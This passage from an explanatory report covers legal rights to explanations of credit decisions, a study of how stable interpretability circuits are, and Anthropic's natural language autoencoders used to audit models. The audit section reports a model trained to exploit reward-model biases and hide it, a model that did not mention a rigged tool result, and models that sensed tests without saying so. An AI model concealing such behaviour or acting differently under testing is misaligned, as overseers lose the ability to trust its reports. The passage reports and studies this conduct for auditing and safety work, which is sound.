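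When a decision is fully automated, the GDPR generally lets the person give her point of view and contest the result. The Court reasoned that she can hardly do this without understanding the reasons for the decision, and concluded that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated procedure worked and of its result.

The firm therefore has to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets her understand which of her data it used, even if the system is complicated. Giving her only a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be concise and intelligible enough. The Court of Justice of the European Union suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, but the Vienna court has to settle the dispute itself, according to the press release *Automated credit assessment*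 (2025).

A complete record of a neural network's calculations would clearly fail this test if a company simply sent it to a customer. A circuit diagram would very likely fail too.

With the words "actually applied", the Court in effect requires an explanation to be faithful as well as brief, because a short, clear explanation can still describe something other than what the company did. CK's explanation was short, but if the Vienna court confirms that the firm used a worse result than the one it sent her, the firm must explain the difference. This is a contrastive question in which the foil is the result the firm sent her.

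Even a good answer might not tell CK what would have got her the phone. Langenbucher and Bauer, in *Explaining Credit Scores*, point out that there were two automated decisions. Dun & Bradstreet calculated a score, and the phone company then presumably compared it with a minimum. The case concerned only the score. If CK learned that having one credit card fewer would have raised her score by five points, she still wouldn't know whether that would have been enough.

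### Two readers of one system

Austrian law generally denied people access to information about themselves if it would reveal a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule. A company that thinks some of the information is a trade secret, or contains other people's protected data, must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. A judge might therefore read the formula and a year of other people's scores even if CK receives a few sentences about the same system.

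This arrangement makes some contrastive questions much easier to answer than others. A company can answer "Why didn't you approve me?" with only the applicant's own file and some hypothetical changes to it. To answer "Why me and not my neighbour?", it also needs the neighbour's file, and the neighbour has privacy rights too. CK may have to rely on a court to make that comparison for her.

Commentators disagree about whether the judgment is good for consumers. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) calls it a first step, although consumers still have no direct right to see how much each piece of data counts. Langenbucher and Bauer worry more about what consumers lose without the formula. Few consumers could use the formula themselves, but experts could simplify it, look for faults and help people bring cases.

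That criticism seems right about the value of experts but slightly too strong about the judgment. The Court said that sending a formula is not enough, which doesn't stop an authority or court from also ordering a company to disclose one.

### Counterfactuals as a legal proposal

The Court's suggestion closely resembles a 2018 proposal by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. They wanted companies to state the smallest change that would have led to a better outcome, without having to explain the system's internal logic. Such a statement should help a person understand the decision, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what to change to get a different result in future. The Swiss banking-law centre CDBF makes this connection in *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* and considers such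 statements a good way to explain a score.

Companies also have reasons to like the proposal. Langenbucher and Bauer note that methods for generating counterfactuals work with any kind of scoring model, and that a few counterfactuals typically reveal too little for anyone to reconstruct the model.

But "the smallest change" is hard to define. The invented loan applicant could have got her loan by owing less, earning more or having been in her job longer, and somebody has to decide which of these changes is smallest. An explanation can also serve one of the three aims without serving another. "We would have accepted you if you were ten years older" might give a customer excellent grounds for a complaint, but she can't change her age. "We would have accepted you with one credit card fewer" shows her what to do next but gives her little to contest.

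Given the mixed results of the user trials, a court that accepts a counterfactual explanation as intelligible shouldn't assume that the person who received it understood the decision.

### The AI Act's four readers

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for informing different audiences. If a software company sells a bank a system that scores loan applicants, the Act calls the software company the provider and the bank the deployer. Credit scoring is listed in Annex III, which covers areas where AI could seriously affect people's lives, and the Act treats most systems on this list as high-risk. The table shows the main duties to inform people about such a system.

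| Provision | Who informs whom | Main content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annex IV | Provider informs authorities | Purpose, general logic, design choices, data, testing |
| Article 13 | Provider informs deployer | Accuracy, limitations, known risks, help with interpreting outputs |
| Article 14 | Provider equips the deployer's human overseers | Means to understand, monitor, override and stop the system |
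| Article 86 | Deployer informs the affected person | Role of the AI system and main elements of the decision |

The technical documentation is the fullest account. The European Commission's *Annex IV* starts with basic facts such as the system's purpose, its version and how it interacts with other software. The provider must also explain the main design choices and the reasons for them. That explanation would suit the inspector who asked about the fridge alarm's threshold.

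Under the current rules, reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider must keep this file available to national authorities for ten years. If an authority makes a reasoned request, the provider must also supply everything necessary to show that the system meets the requirements.

Article 13 requires the instructions given to the bank to be concise, complete, correct and clear. They must include information that helps explain the system's outputs, but only "where applicable", so a provider whose system offers no way of explaining its outputs may have little such information to include.

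Article 14 requires that the people at the bank who oversee the system be able to interpret its outputs correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available, and to disregard those outputs when necessary. They must also stay aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems. Buçinca and colleagues' trial suggests that explanations alone may not prevent this over-reliance.

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives the applicant herself a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the bank of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the bank based the decision on the system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

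Unlike the GDPR right in CK's case, this right does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it could help someone whose loan officer read the score and then refused her. To explain the system's role, the bank would have to say whether the officer just followed the score or also considered other things, and research on the network would not reveal that. Article 86 adds nothing where EU law already provides the same right, as the GDPR does for CK.

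### When the rules apply

The AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. According to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and did not publish their first standard for the Act until October 2026.

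The requirements now start on 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, including those for credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, though this date has to be inferred. The amended article on dates, set out in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 13 and 14 and the duty to prepare the Annex IV file. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which stays under the general rule.

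The right to an explanation under Article 86 could be difficult to use before December 2027. It concerns high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the provision that classifies those systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. A bank could argue that none of these systems legally counts as high-risk yet. An applicant could reply that the list is already part of the Act and that Article 86 refers to it directly.

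The amended Article 111 is worse for the applicant. If a high-risk system was on the market before the postponed rules start in December 2027, the Act applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly from that date. "Operators" includes deployers such as the bank. Every system in use today was on the market before then, so a literal reading seems to exempt the bank until such a change is made. For systems intended for public authorities, the final deadline to comply is 2 August 2030.

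A court might read this exemption more narrowly, because the regulation's preamble describes it as a way to give providers more time, and a bank should not need years to explain its own decision. Until one does, an applicant in 2026 would be unwise to depend on Article 86. The GDPR is a safer basis if the decision about her was fully automated.

### Principal reasons in the United States

American lenders have a much older duty. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, an applicant who is refused credit is entitled to the specific principal reasons, which the lender gives in an adverse action notice. Saying that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough. The official commentary on Regulation B sets no fixed number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help.

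The commentary also describes two acceptable ways to choose reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. It then reports the factors on which she fell furthest behind. These invented figures are for an applicant who scores 45 when the pass mark is 60:

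| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 20 | 24 | 35 |
| Debts | 15 | 24 | 26 |
| Time at address | 10 | 12 | 14 |

Her largest shortfall is on debts (9 points) when she is compared with people who just passed, but on income (15 points) when she is compared with all applicants. The commentary lets the lender use either contrast class, so the lender could lawfully put either reason first. An applicant who doesn't know which class her lender used may draw the wrong lesson from the notice.

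Principal reasons are selective, but they are not counterfactuals. If the notice lists the applicant's debts first, she may think paying them off would get her the loan. But reducing her debts to the level of applicants who just passed would raise her score only to 54, still 6 points short.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published two circulars about how this duty applies to algorithms. Under the first, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), lenders can't excuse a failure to comply by saying that their technology is too complicated or opaque to understand, according to the law firm Krieg DeVault. In the second, from 2023, the CFPB warned lenders not to rely on the reasons listed in sample forms when those didn't reflect the real ones.

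Neither circular is still in force. The CFPB (2025) withdrew both, along with many other guidance documents, in a notice of 12 May 2025, and lists them in its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The National Consumer Law Center, a consumer advocacy group, counts 67 withdrawn documents and points out that the notice did not dispute what any of them said (*Federal Agency Interpretation*). The bureau withdrew them largely because it had adopted a general policy against issuing guidance.

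The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, so lenders that use algorithms still have to give specific principal reasons. But applicants have lost the bureau's official support for a strict reading of that duty. A lender that cites a vague reason such as "purchasing history" can now more easily argue that it is specific enough.

### Is mechanistic evidence required?

None of these texts names mechanistic evidence. The Court of Justice did refer to "the mechanism involved in automated decision-making", but it meant the whole procedure that led to CK's result. Annex IV's "general logic" and Article 14's "interpretation tools" are broad enough to include a circuit or a study of a network's features. They are also broad enough for a provider to leave such things out and rely on descriptions of the design, the data and the tests. (Whether circuits are stable enough to belong in an Annex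 IV file is a separate question, which a repeated-analysis study helps to answer.)

For many decision subjects, this omission matters little. A company can find out whether having one fewer credit card would have changed a score by changing that number and running the system again. It doesn't need to know about the network's internal parts, and an authority with access to the system can check the answer in the same way.

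Rerunning the system with an entry changed is less informative when the network may be inferring something that isn't in the file. Suppose the law forbids a lender to use ethnicity, and the applicant's file doesn't mention it, so there is no entry to change. A regulator could compare results for different groups, but it might also want evidence about the activations to find out whether the network infers ethnicity from surnames and shopping habits. The texts allow authorities to consider such evidence but don't oblige anyone to produce it.

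The law therefore gives decision subjects a selective explanation, covering the principal reasons in the United States and the main elements of the decision under Article 86 of the AI Act. Under the GDPR, the explanation may well be counterfactual too. Authorities can get much fuller documentation, and in some cases access to the system itself. The amended Act lets the EU's AI Office order companies under its direct supervision to provide access to their AI systems and explain them.

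### When a short reason hides the important one

A true reason can still be misleading. Suppose a credit agency scores a woman at 57 when she needs 60, having deducted 10 points for her address and 4 for her third credit card. The agency tells her, correctly, that she would have passed with two cards, since she would have scored 61, but it doesn't mention her address. If most people in her neighbourhood belong to an ethnic minority, the agency has left out the reason that might have led her to call a lawyer. She may even conclude that her address made no difference.

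Langenbucher and Bauer think this risk is built into a system where only the company can generate counterfactuals. The company has an interest in choosing examples that make its decisions look good, and people without access to the model can't easily tell what the company has left out. Langenbucher and Bauer propose a neutral intermediary, probably a public body, that would examine the model directly, write standardised explanations and give them to consumers on request.

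Defenders of the present rules can reply that the short explanation is not the only safeguard, because authorities can get more information. Under the GDPR, supervisory authorities can demand all the information they need to do their work. Under the AI Act, bodies that enforce laws against discrimination can ask for a system's documentation through the authority that supervises the market. These bodies are also better placed to spot discrimination, which often shows up only when many files are compared. Even a complete account of the woman's score wouldn't tell her how the agency treats people in other neighbourhoods.

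The reply holds only if an authority actually checks. CK spent years on a dispute over €10 a month, and at one point the body responsible for enforcing her rights sided with the company. She also had an unusually obvious reason to complain, because her very good score was hard to reconcile with the refusal. The woman with three credit cards has received a plausible explanation and useful advice, so she will probably cancel a card rather than complain.

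Authorities that wait for complaints will therefore miss many of the explanations that most need checking. They could instead sample the explanations a company has sent, rerun the system for the people who received them, and see which larger factors the company left out. This would take much less work than having a public body write every explanation, and it would give companies a reason to mention the address.

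## A repeated-analysis study: whether circuits yield a stable statement

A company could cite a circuit in its Annex IV file to describe the general logic of its system. An authority checking that description might ask another analyst to find the circuit again, using the same software on the same network. Each analyst would have to choose many settings, and competent analysts could choose differently. If their circuits led to different statements, the authority would not know which to believe, even though neither analyst had made a mistake.

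*Explanation Multiplicity*, a study by Ajay Pravin Mahale, measured how often this would happen. No analysts took part. Mahale used multiverse analysis, a method from psychology in which researchers run every defensible version of an analysis to see how much the conclusion depends on their choices. The study examined how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about John, Mary and the drink.

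### From settings to statements

Anyone looking for a circuit has to decide how to score the network's connections, what to put in place of the activations they remove, and which changed sentences to take the replacements from. They also have to choose a measure of performance, a threshold, a wording for the prompts and a sample of prompts. Mahale took every option for these seven choices from a published implementation and ran all the combinations:

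6 scoring methods × 22 kinds of replacement × 4 measures × 3 thresholds × 2 wordings × 5 samples = 15,840

The 22 kinds of replacement combine two of the choices. Five ways of replacing activations were each used with four kinds of changed sentence, and two other ways needed no changed sentence. A seventh scoring method crashed on every run. Of the 15,840 analyses, 8,279 produced no circuit that met the threshold, leaving 7,561.

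A fixed program then turned each circuit into statements for two readers, with three levels of detail for each reader. The human overseer's statement gives the layers where the behaviour mainly lies (early, middle or late) and classes the circuit as sparse, moderate or distributed, depending on how many components it touches. The statement for the person affected by a decision, who has a right to an explanation under Article 86, starts with the part of the input that mattered most. Mahale did not let a language model write the statements, because the model's own variation would have been impossible to separate from variation in the circuits.

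The flip rate is the chance that two of these analyses, picked at random, give different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / N(N − 1)

N is the number of analyses, and n is the number that gave a particular statement. At the middle level of detail, the overseer's statement had nine versions:

| Layers | Circuit | Analyses (n) | Share | n(n − 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | Distributed | 3,107 | 41.1% | 9,650,342 |
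| Late | Sparse | 2,153 | 28.5% | 4,633,256 |
| Late | Moderate | 657 | 8.7% | 430,992 |
| Late | Distributed | 489 | 6.5% | 238,632 |
| Early | Sparse | 477 | 6.3% | 227,052 |
| Middle | Moderate | 283 | 3.7% | 79,806 |
| Middle | Sparse | 269 | 3.6% | 72,092 |
| Middle | Distributed | 90 | 1.2% | 8,010 |
| Early | Moderate | 36 | 0.5% | 1,260 |
| Total | | 7,561 | | 15,341,442 |

N(N − 1) is 7,561 × 7,560 = 57,161,160, so F = 1 − 15,341,442 / 57,161,160 = 0.73. Nearly three in four pairs disagree. With nine statements, the rate would be highest, at about 0.89, if all nine were equally common.

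Of the two most common statements, one places the behaviour in the early layers and the other places it in the late layers. Across all nine statements, about 42% of pairs disagree in this way. Mahale regards this as a contradiction, not a difference of emphasis. The statements do contradict each other as worded, but the rule assigns each circuit to only one group of layers. The circuit Wang and colleagues described runs from early heads that detect the repeated name to late heads that copy the other name, so both statements could describe parts of the same process.

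### When a statement is fit to file

Mahale proposes that a company should file a statement only if its most common version appears in a set share of all the defensible analyses. The study tested thresholds of 95%, 90% and 80%. The most common version of the overseer's statement reached 41%. The affected person's statement came closest, at 73%, in its coarsest form, which had only two versions. Even then, 39.5% of pairs of analyses disagreed.

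This criterion spares a regulator from deciding which settings are correct. But it measures agreement, and analysts will always agree on a vague enough statement. Every analyst could sign "the behaviour involves several parts of the network", and an overseer would learn nothing from it. The 80% standard is also fairly lenient. If the other 20% of analyses all gave the same rival statement, 32% of pairs of analyses would still disagree, more than the 20% Mahale had set in advance as the mark of an unstable statement.

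The company also draws up the list of defensible settings. Mahale would require a citation for each option on the list, but a company could still keep the list short and leave out inconvenient options, so an authority would need to check for missing ones.

### Tiny circuits and huge ones

Much of the disagreement comes from circuit size. The circuits had between 10 and 10,000 of the network's 32,491 connections. All the circuits with 5,000 or more connections yielded the same statement. The published counts imply that this statement was "early layers, distributed", and that these circuits account for 2,692 of the 3,107 analyses that yielded it. "Late layers, sparse" can only come from circuits that touch few components. The disagreement between early and late layers is therefore largely between very large and very small circuits.

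Mahale therefore removed size from the overseer's statement, leaving only the layers, and compared circuits only with others of the same size. The flip rate fell to 27%, compared with 38% for random sets of connections of the same sizes, so the circuits contain some information about where the behaviour is.

The stable statements came from the largest circuits. A circuit with 10,000 connections includes almost a third of the network, so it is hardly a selective explanation. A circuit with 10 connections is short enough to show to somebody, but the smallest circuits gave the right name only about 51% of the time, about as often as guessing between the two names. A careful analyst would not report such a circuit, and circuits with 10 connections make up a third of the 7,561, so the 73% probably overstates how often careful analysts would disagree.

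It may also overstate the disagreement because it treats every combination of settings as equally likely. In practice, analysts copy each other's settings, so two people who learned from the same tutorial might well agree, though their agreement would not be evidence that they were right.

Another weakness is that the study discarded analyses that produced no statement, which skewed the results toward one measure. Of the 3,960 analyses that used each measure, 3,947 produced a statement with comprehensiveness, but only 877 did with sufficiency. Comprehensiveness therefore supplied 52% of the results instead of a quarter. However, Mahale had fixed the plan before running the main analyses and had drafted an abstract for either outcome.

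The rule that turns circuits into statements is one author's choice. Moving the boundaries between sparse, moderate and distributed changed the flip rate only slightly, to between 70% and 77%, but a different rule might produce statements that don't mention layers. Hu and colleagues point out that an algorithm can stay the same while the components that implement it change. "The network finds the repeated name and copies the other one" might be a much more stable statement than one about layers, and an overseer would learn more from it. But someone would have to interpret each circuit to write such a statement, and those interpretations might differ too.

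The study covers one small model and one task. Mahale planned to repeat it on another small model, Pythia-160m, but had not done so when the study appeared. Circuits may be less stable in larger models, since Méloux and colleagues found that they varied more between samples of prompts in Llama-3.2-1B than in GPT-2 small.

### Different answers or different questions?

A defender of circuits could reply that many of these analyses never conflicted, because changing the second prompt or the replacement method changes the contrastive question, as Joseph Miller and colleagues argued.

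In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026), a small model answered two-option questions about capital cities, such as Paris or Stockholm. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut its preference for the right answer by 27%. Replacing their activations with those from other capital questions made almost no difference. The neurons seem to help the model answer this type of question, but there is no evidence that they help it choose Paris rather than Stockholm.

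The reply applies to some of Mahale's seven choices but not to others. The table's middle column is a judgment based on the theory of contrast, and the last column gives the flip rate when every analyst makes the same choice.

| Choice | Can it change the question? | Flip rate once standardised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What replaces an activation | Yes, the contrast class | 70% |
| Which changed sentences | Yes, the foil | 71% |
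| Measure of performance | Partly, since some measures compare two names and others all words | 59% |
| Wording of the prompts | Slightly | 72% |
| Scoring method | Mostly not | 70% |
| Threshold | No, only how much to leave out | 71% |
| Sample of prompts | No | 73% |

If different foils were the main cause of the disagreement, using the same changed sentences in every analysis should have removed most of it, but this reduced it by only about two percentage points. That seems to count against the reply, but Mahale standardised the choices one at a time. The same study attributes 79% of the variation in circuit size to particular combinations of replacement method and changed sentences, and differences in size account for much of the disagreement. Fixing both choices together might therefore reduce the disagreement far more than fixing either alone, so a test of the reply would need to fix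 both.

Better evidence against the reply comes from research that kept the question the same. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that do the name task, with a penalty for reusing connections from a circuit already found. Two of the circuits each chose the right name every time, yet they shared only 96 of the 2,351 connections that appeared in either, or 4.1%. The replacement method and the measure were the same for both, so different foils can't explain the difference.

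Yavuz found something similar with an explicit foil. One question about *The Lion King* has the answer Scar, but the model must first identify Simba, the main character. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from a simpler question, whose answer is Simba, usually made the model answer Simba instead. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons, and did the same for similar questions in three models. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. Yavuz identified these pairs from the models' scores and did not check them by having the models generate answers. Such pairs were more common when a model had low confidence in its original answer.

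Perhaps such circuits differ only in their parts and do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found this for a copying task, where a core of connections common to most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance in all but the smallest of five models. Mahale answers that the circuits in the multiverse study were not interchangeable. Two of them typically agreed on which examples they got right about 60% of the time, but that is almost exactly what chance would produce, given how often each was right. (Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.)

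This shows that one circuit can't replace another on particular sentences, but it is weaker evidence that the circuits compute different things. Many of the small circuits barely did the task. The larger ones made few errors, and those errors may reflect what the analysis removed more than how the circuit works. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested the computation more directly by swapping activations between conditions, but it varied only the input words and the random draws. Both studies could be right about their own circuits.

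### Several right answers, several audiences

Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability from non-identifiability, which means that even unlimited data could not single out one circuit. Instability can also come from small samples or rough approximations, so a high flip rate doesn't prove non-identifiability. But in earlier work, Méloux and others enumerated every candidate explanation of some toy networks. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and that one circuit could have several interpretations. Chen and colleagues' two circuits suggest that the same is true of a real language model.

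How much this matters depends on the audience. An engineer who wants to change an answer can use any set of neurons that works. An auditor who disables a circuit behind some hidden behaviour has a harder job, because another circuit may be able to produce the same behaviour. The auditor would have to retest the model and perhaps search for more circuits.

Non-uniqueness causes the most trouble for a regulator, because the point of a filed statement is that somebody else can check it. The statement could describe only what most circuits have in common. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends a similar approach, repeating the search and keeping the connections that most runs select. But this could fail, because when Chen and colleagues collected 20 good circuits for the name task, the part common to all of them kept shrinking. They were deliberately looking for circuits with little in common,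 however, and an ordinary repeated search might find a larger core.

Differences between circuits may hardly affect the loan applicant, because the lender can answer her with a counterfactual, which doesn't depend on a circuit. There may be several counterfactuals, but they are compatible. The differences would matter if the lender used a circuit to tell her which part of her application the network had relied on. Another analyst's circuit might point to her address instead of her debt, and she couldn't know that the lender could have sent her that explanation.

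### Checking other people's circuits

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) describes a real disagreement of this sort, in which two peer-reviewed studies reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study, by other researchers, found that both were partly correct, but that their methods had made them impossible to compare. A flip rate would have shown only that the two studies disagreed, not what each had got right.

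The paper proposes a shared platform where researchers can keep reviewing findings after publication and post replications, failed experiments and criticisms that would not warrant their own paper. Useful practices from these discussions would become guidelines for auditors. Software would also track which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on, and warn people who rely on a claim if one of its assumptions turned out to be false. The paper answers the objection that standards might stifle a young field by saying they should be minimal and easy to revise. It also notes that the platform depends on people using it, and that these users have not yet been recruited.

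Reviewers would need to agree on what counts as the same result. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, studied models that predict the next step of a simple proof. Circuits from two versions of a model seemed to share most of their top attention heads when the software broke ties between equally scored heads in a fixed order. The overlap fell sharply when the software broke ties at random, and was low throughout when they compared groups of connections instead of heads. They recommend that researchers always report which kind of circuit they extracted, how they extracted it and how they compared it with others.

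Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers redraw their sample of prompts at least 100 times and call a circuit stable only if the resulting circuits overlap by more than 0.8 on average. *Certified Circuits* (2026) offers guarantees that a circuit will stay the same when the examples change somewhat. Both would be useful, but in Mahale's study the sample of prompts was the least influential of the seven choices. Two analysts who measured performance differently could still report different circuits, even if each circuit passed both tests.

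## Audit reports: internal states put into words for investigators

Mahale's program turned circuits into short statements about layers, but an auditor looking for hidden behaviour needs to know much more than where in the network something happens. Researchers have also trained verbalizers, language models that describe another model's activations in ordinary words. If verbalizers were reliable, a company could save the activations from one decision, and an auditor, a regulator and a customer could each read a description of them without learning what a circuit is.

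Auditors and safety researchers are the hardest of these readers to serve. An auditor may have only a vague suspicion that something is wrong and need help deciding what to ask, whereas a loan applicant knows which decision she wants explained. Auditors also can't rely on the model's own account, which may be false if the model is deceptive. Before they accuse a company of building a deceptive model, they need evidence that others can check.

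### Turning an activation into words and back

In May 2026, Anthropic published a verbalizer that it had already used to audit its own models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a pair of language models trained together, called a natural language autoencoder (NLA). The verbalizer takes one activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor is trained to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone.

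Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so the researchers can't mark the descriptions directly. They measure how far the rebuilt activation is from the original:

error = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

Here h is the original activation, V(h) is the verbalizer's description of it, and R is the reconstructor. The double bars stand for the distance between the two lists of numbers. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the error and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lower it.

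The researchers then compare this error with that of a system that always guesses the average activation:

share of variance recovered = 1 − (NLA's error / error from guessing the average)

If the NLA's error is 0.12 and guessing the average gives an error of 0.40, the share is 1 − 0.12 / 0.40 = 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models recovered between 0.6 and 0.8. The formula compares only lists of numbers, so these scores do not mean that 60% to 80% of the NLAs' sentences are true.

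The formula doesn't require readable English either. In some early experiments, the descriptions became garbled while the score went up. The researchers therefore first trained the verbalizer and reconstructor on another Claude model's guesses about what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of various text snippets. A penalty then kept the verbalizer close to the style of those guesses. To check whether the descriptions contained a hidden code, the researchers reworded them, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructor did only slightly worse with these altered versions.

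### Why Russian rather than English?

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its auditors noticed that early versions sometimes answered an English prompt in Russian or another language. They had no obvious hypothesis for why the model had answered in Russian rather than English, so they ran the NLA over the conversation and read the resulting descriptions.

The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote a word of it, and suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker writing in English. The references to Russian began before the word "vodka", an apparent clue in the prompt, and the model still answered in Russian when the auditors changed "vodka" to "champagne".

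The auditors then counted the languages mentioned in the descriptions of five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model was about to use and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. This helps explain why the model chose Russian rather than Korean, and it rules out the possibility that the verbalizer just mentions foreign languages a lot.

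But a belief that the user's first language is Russian doesn't fully explain why the model didn't answer in English. Plenty of Russian speakers write to chatbots in English and want an English reply. The auditors suspected that somebody had translated foreign prompts into English for the training data and left the responses in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to look for slight signs of the user's "real" language and answer in it. The auditors searched the training data and found such pairs. Correcting them and retraining the model would test more strongly whether the pairs had caused the switching.

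This case partly supports the idea that one internal record could serve several listeners. A short answer to the user's question, "The model mistook you for a Russian speaker", comes almost directly from the descriptions. An engineer would need the list of faulty training examples, which the descriptions only helped the auditors find. A regulator might ask how the company checks its translations, and the activations don't contain that information.

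In another case from the same audit, a user asked the model to work out a sum with a code tool, which the auditors had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before it called the tool. They also referred to deception, but only at the answer itself, so the auditors concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone.

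An attribution graph supported this account by showing that a feature for numbers ending in 91 influenced the answer more than a feature for numbers ending in 92. The graph compared the causes of the fact with those of the foil, whereas the descriptions had supplied only a hypothesis about the fact.

### Suspicions that the model doesn't mention

Safety researchers want such descriptions partly because they may reveal whether a model can tell that it is being tested. If it can, its good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. In one simulation, Claude learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail the engineer and, in one transcript, gave no sign of suspicion, but the descriptions of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

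According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, the descriptions showed signs of such awareness in 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark. The figure was 16% for a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, and less than 1% for ordinary conversations with users. In the destructive-action test, the model never mentioned any suspicion.

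Nobody can observe whether the model believes it is being tested, so the researchers changed things that should affect that belief. When they made the prompts more realistic, for example by rewriting an exam question about a chemical compound as a message from somebody in a lab, signs that the model was aware of being tested generally became rarer. These signs became more common when the researchers pushed the model's activations towards that awareness, and rarer when they pushed the activations the other way.

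Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, reply that these results don't show that the model believes anything about being tested. A state that only registers artificial prompts or exam-style formatting would change in the same ways. The objection is fair because the experiments compare tests with ordinary use, while the disputed claim needs a comparison between believing that something is a test and noticing that it looks like one. A safety researcher may care about either, but only the belief would give the model a reason to behave better than usual.

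### An audit with a known answer

To test whether NLAs help an auditor, the researchers needed a model whose hidden behavior they already knew, so they used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to misbehave. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. According to the study, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

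The auditor was itself an AI agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It won if it discovered that the model knew about the biases and was exploiting them. Finding chocolate in every recipe was not enough. The results depended on how much of the training data the agent could search:

| Training data the auditor could search | Effect of adding an NLA |
| --- | --- |
| None | Wins rose from under 3% to between 12% and 15% |
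| All of it | More wins than without an NLA |
| Only the texts from the first stage | No benefit |

In the last case, the agent often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost at once. With all the data available, it tended to assume the problem came from the later stages of training and looked there. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features, did not reliably help in any of these conditions. They revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for exploiting reward models.

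An auditor that fails at least 85% of the time is unreliable, although a company could run it many times and follow up the promising reports. The NLA also didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agent found. It mainly helped the agent explain behaviours it had already noticed.

Some choices may have made the NLA look better than it would in practice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built it from a copy of the misbehaving model, so the verbalizer's own weights contained knowledge of the invented study, and it could in principle have drawn on that as well as on the activation. They also changed an earlier marking scheme to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. This was reasonable, since the old scheme favoured evidence from the training data, but it helps tools like the NLA. The choice of layer also mattered, as NLAs that read a layer two-thirds of the way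 through the model mentioned individual biases but not the idea of exploiting a reward model.

### False details and fluent reasons

The descriptions contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA named a source that the text never mentions. For Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about a text's general theme were correct, compared with 24% of claims about specific details. A claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Anthropic therefore advises reading for recurring themes and confirming a finding by other means before fully trusting it.

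An auditor can check claims about the text by reading it, but needs an experiment to check claims about what the model is doing with it. In one experiment, the model had to complete a rhyme that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Descriptions of the model's internal state at the end of this line mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's own activation.

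This worked about half the time. Some of the results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". An edit that works half the time is still decent evidence that the description identified something that affects the rhyme, but it is much weaker evidence for the rest of the description.

In summer 2026, other researchers tested how much the head start matters. They trained NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and measured the share of claims that were true of the text. This fell from 21% after a normal head start to 7.6% by the end of training, although the share of variance recovered rose from 0.61 to 0.70.

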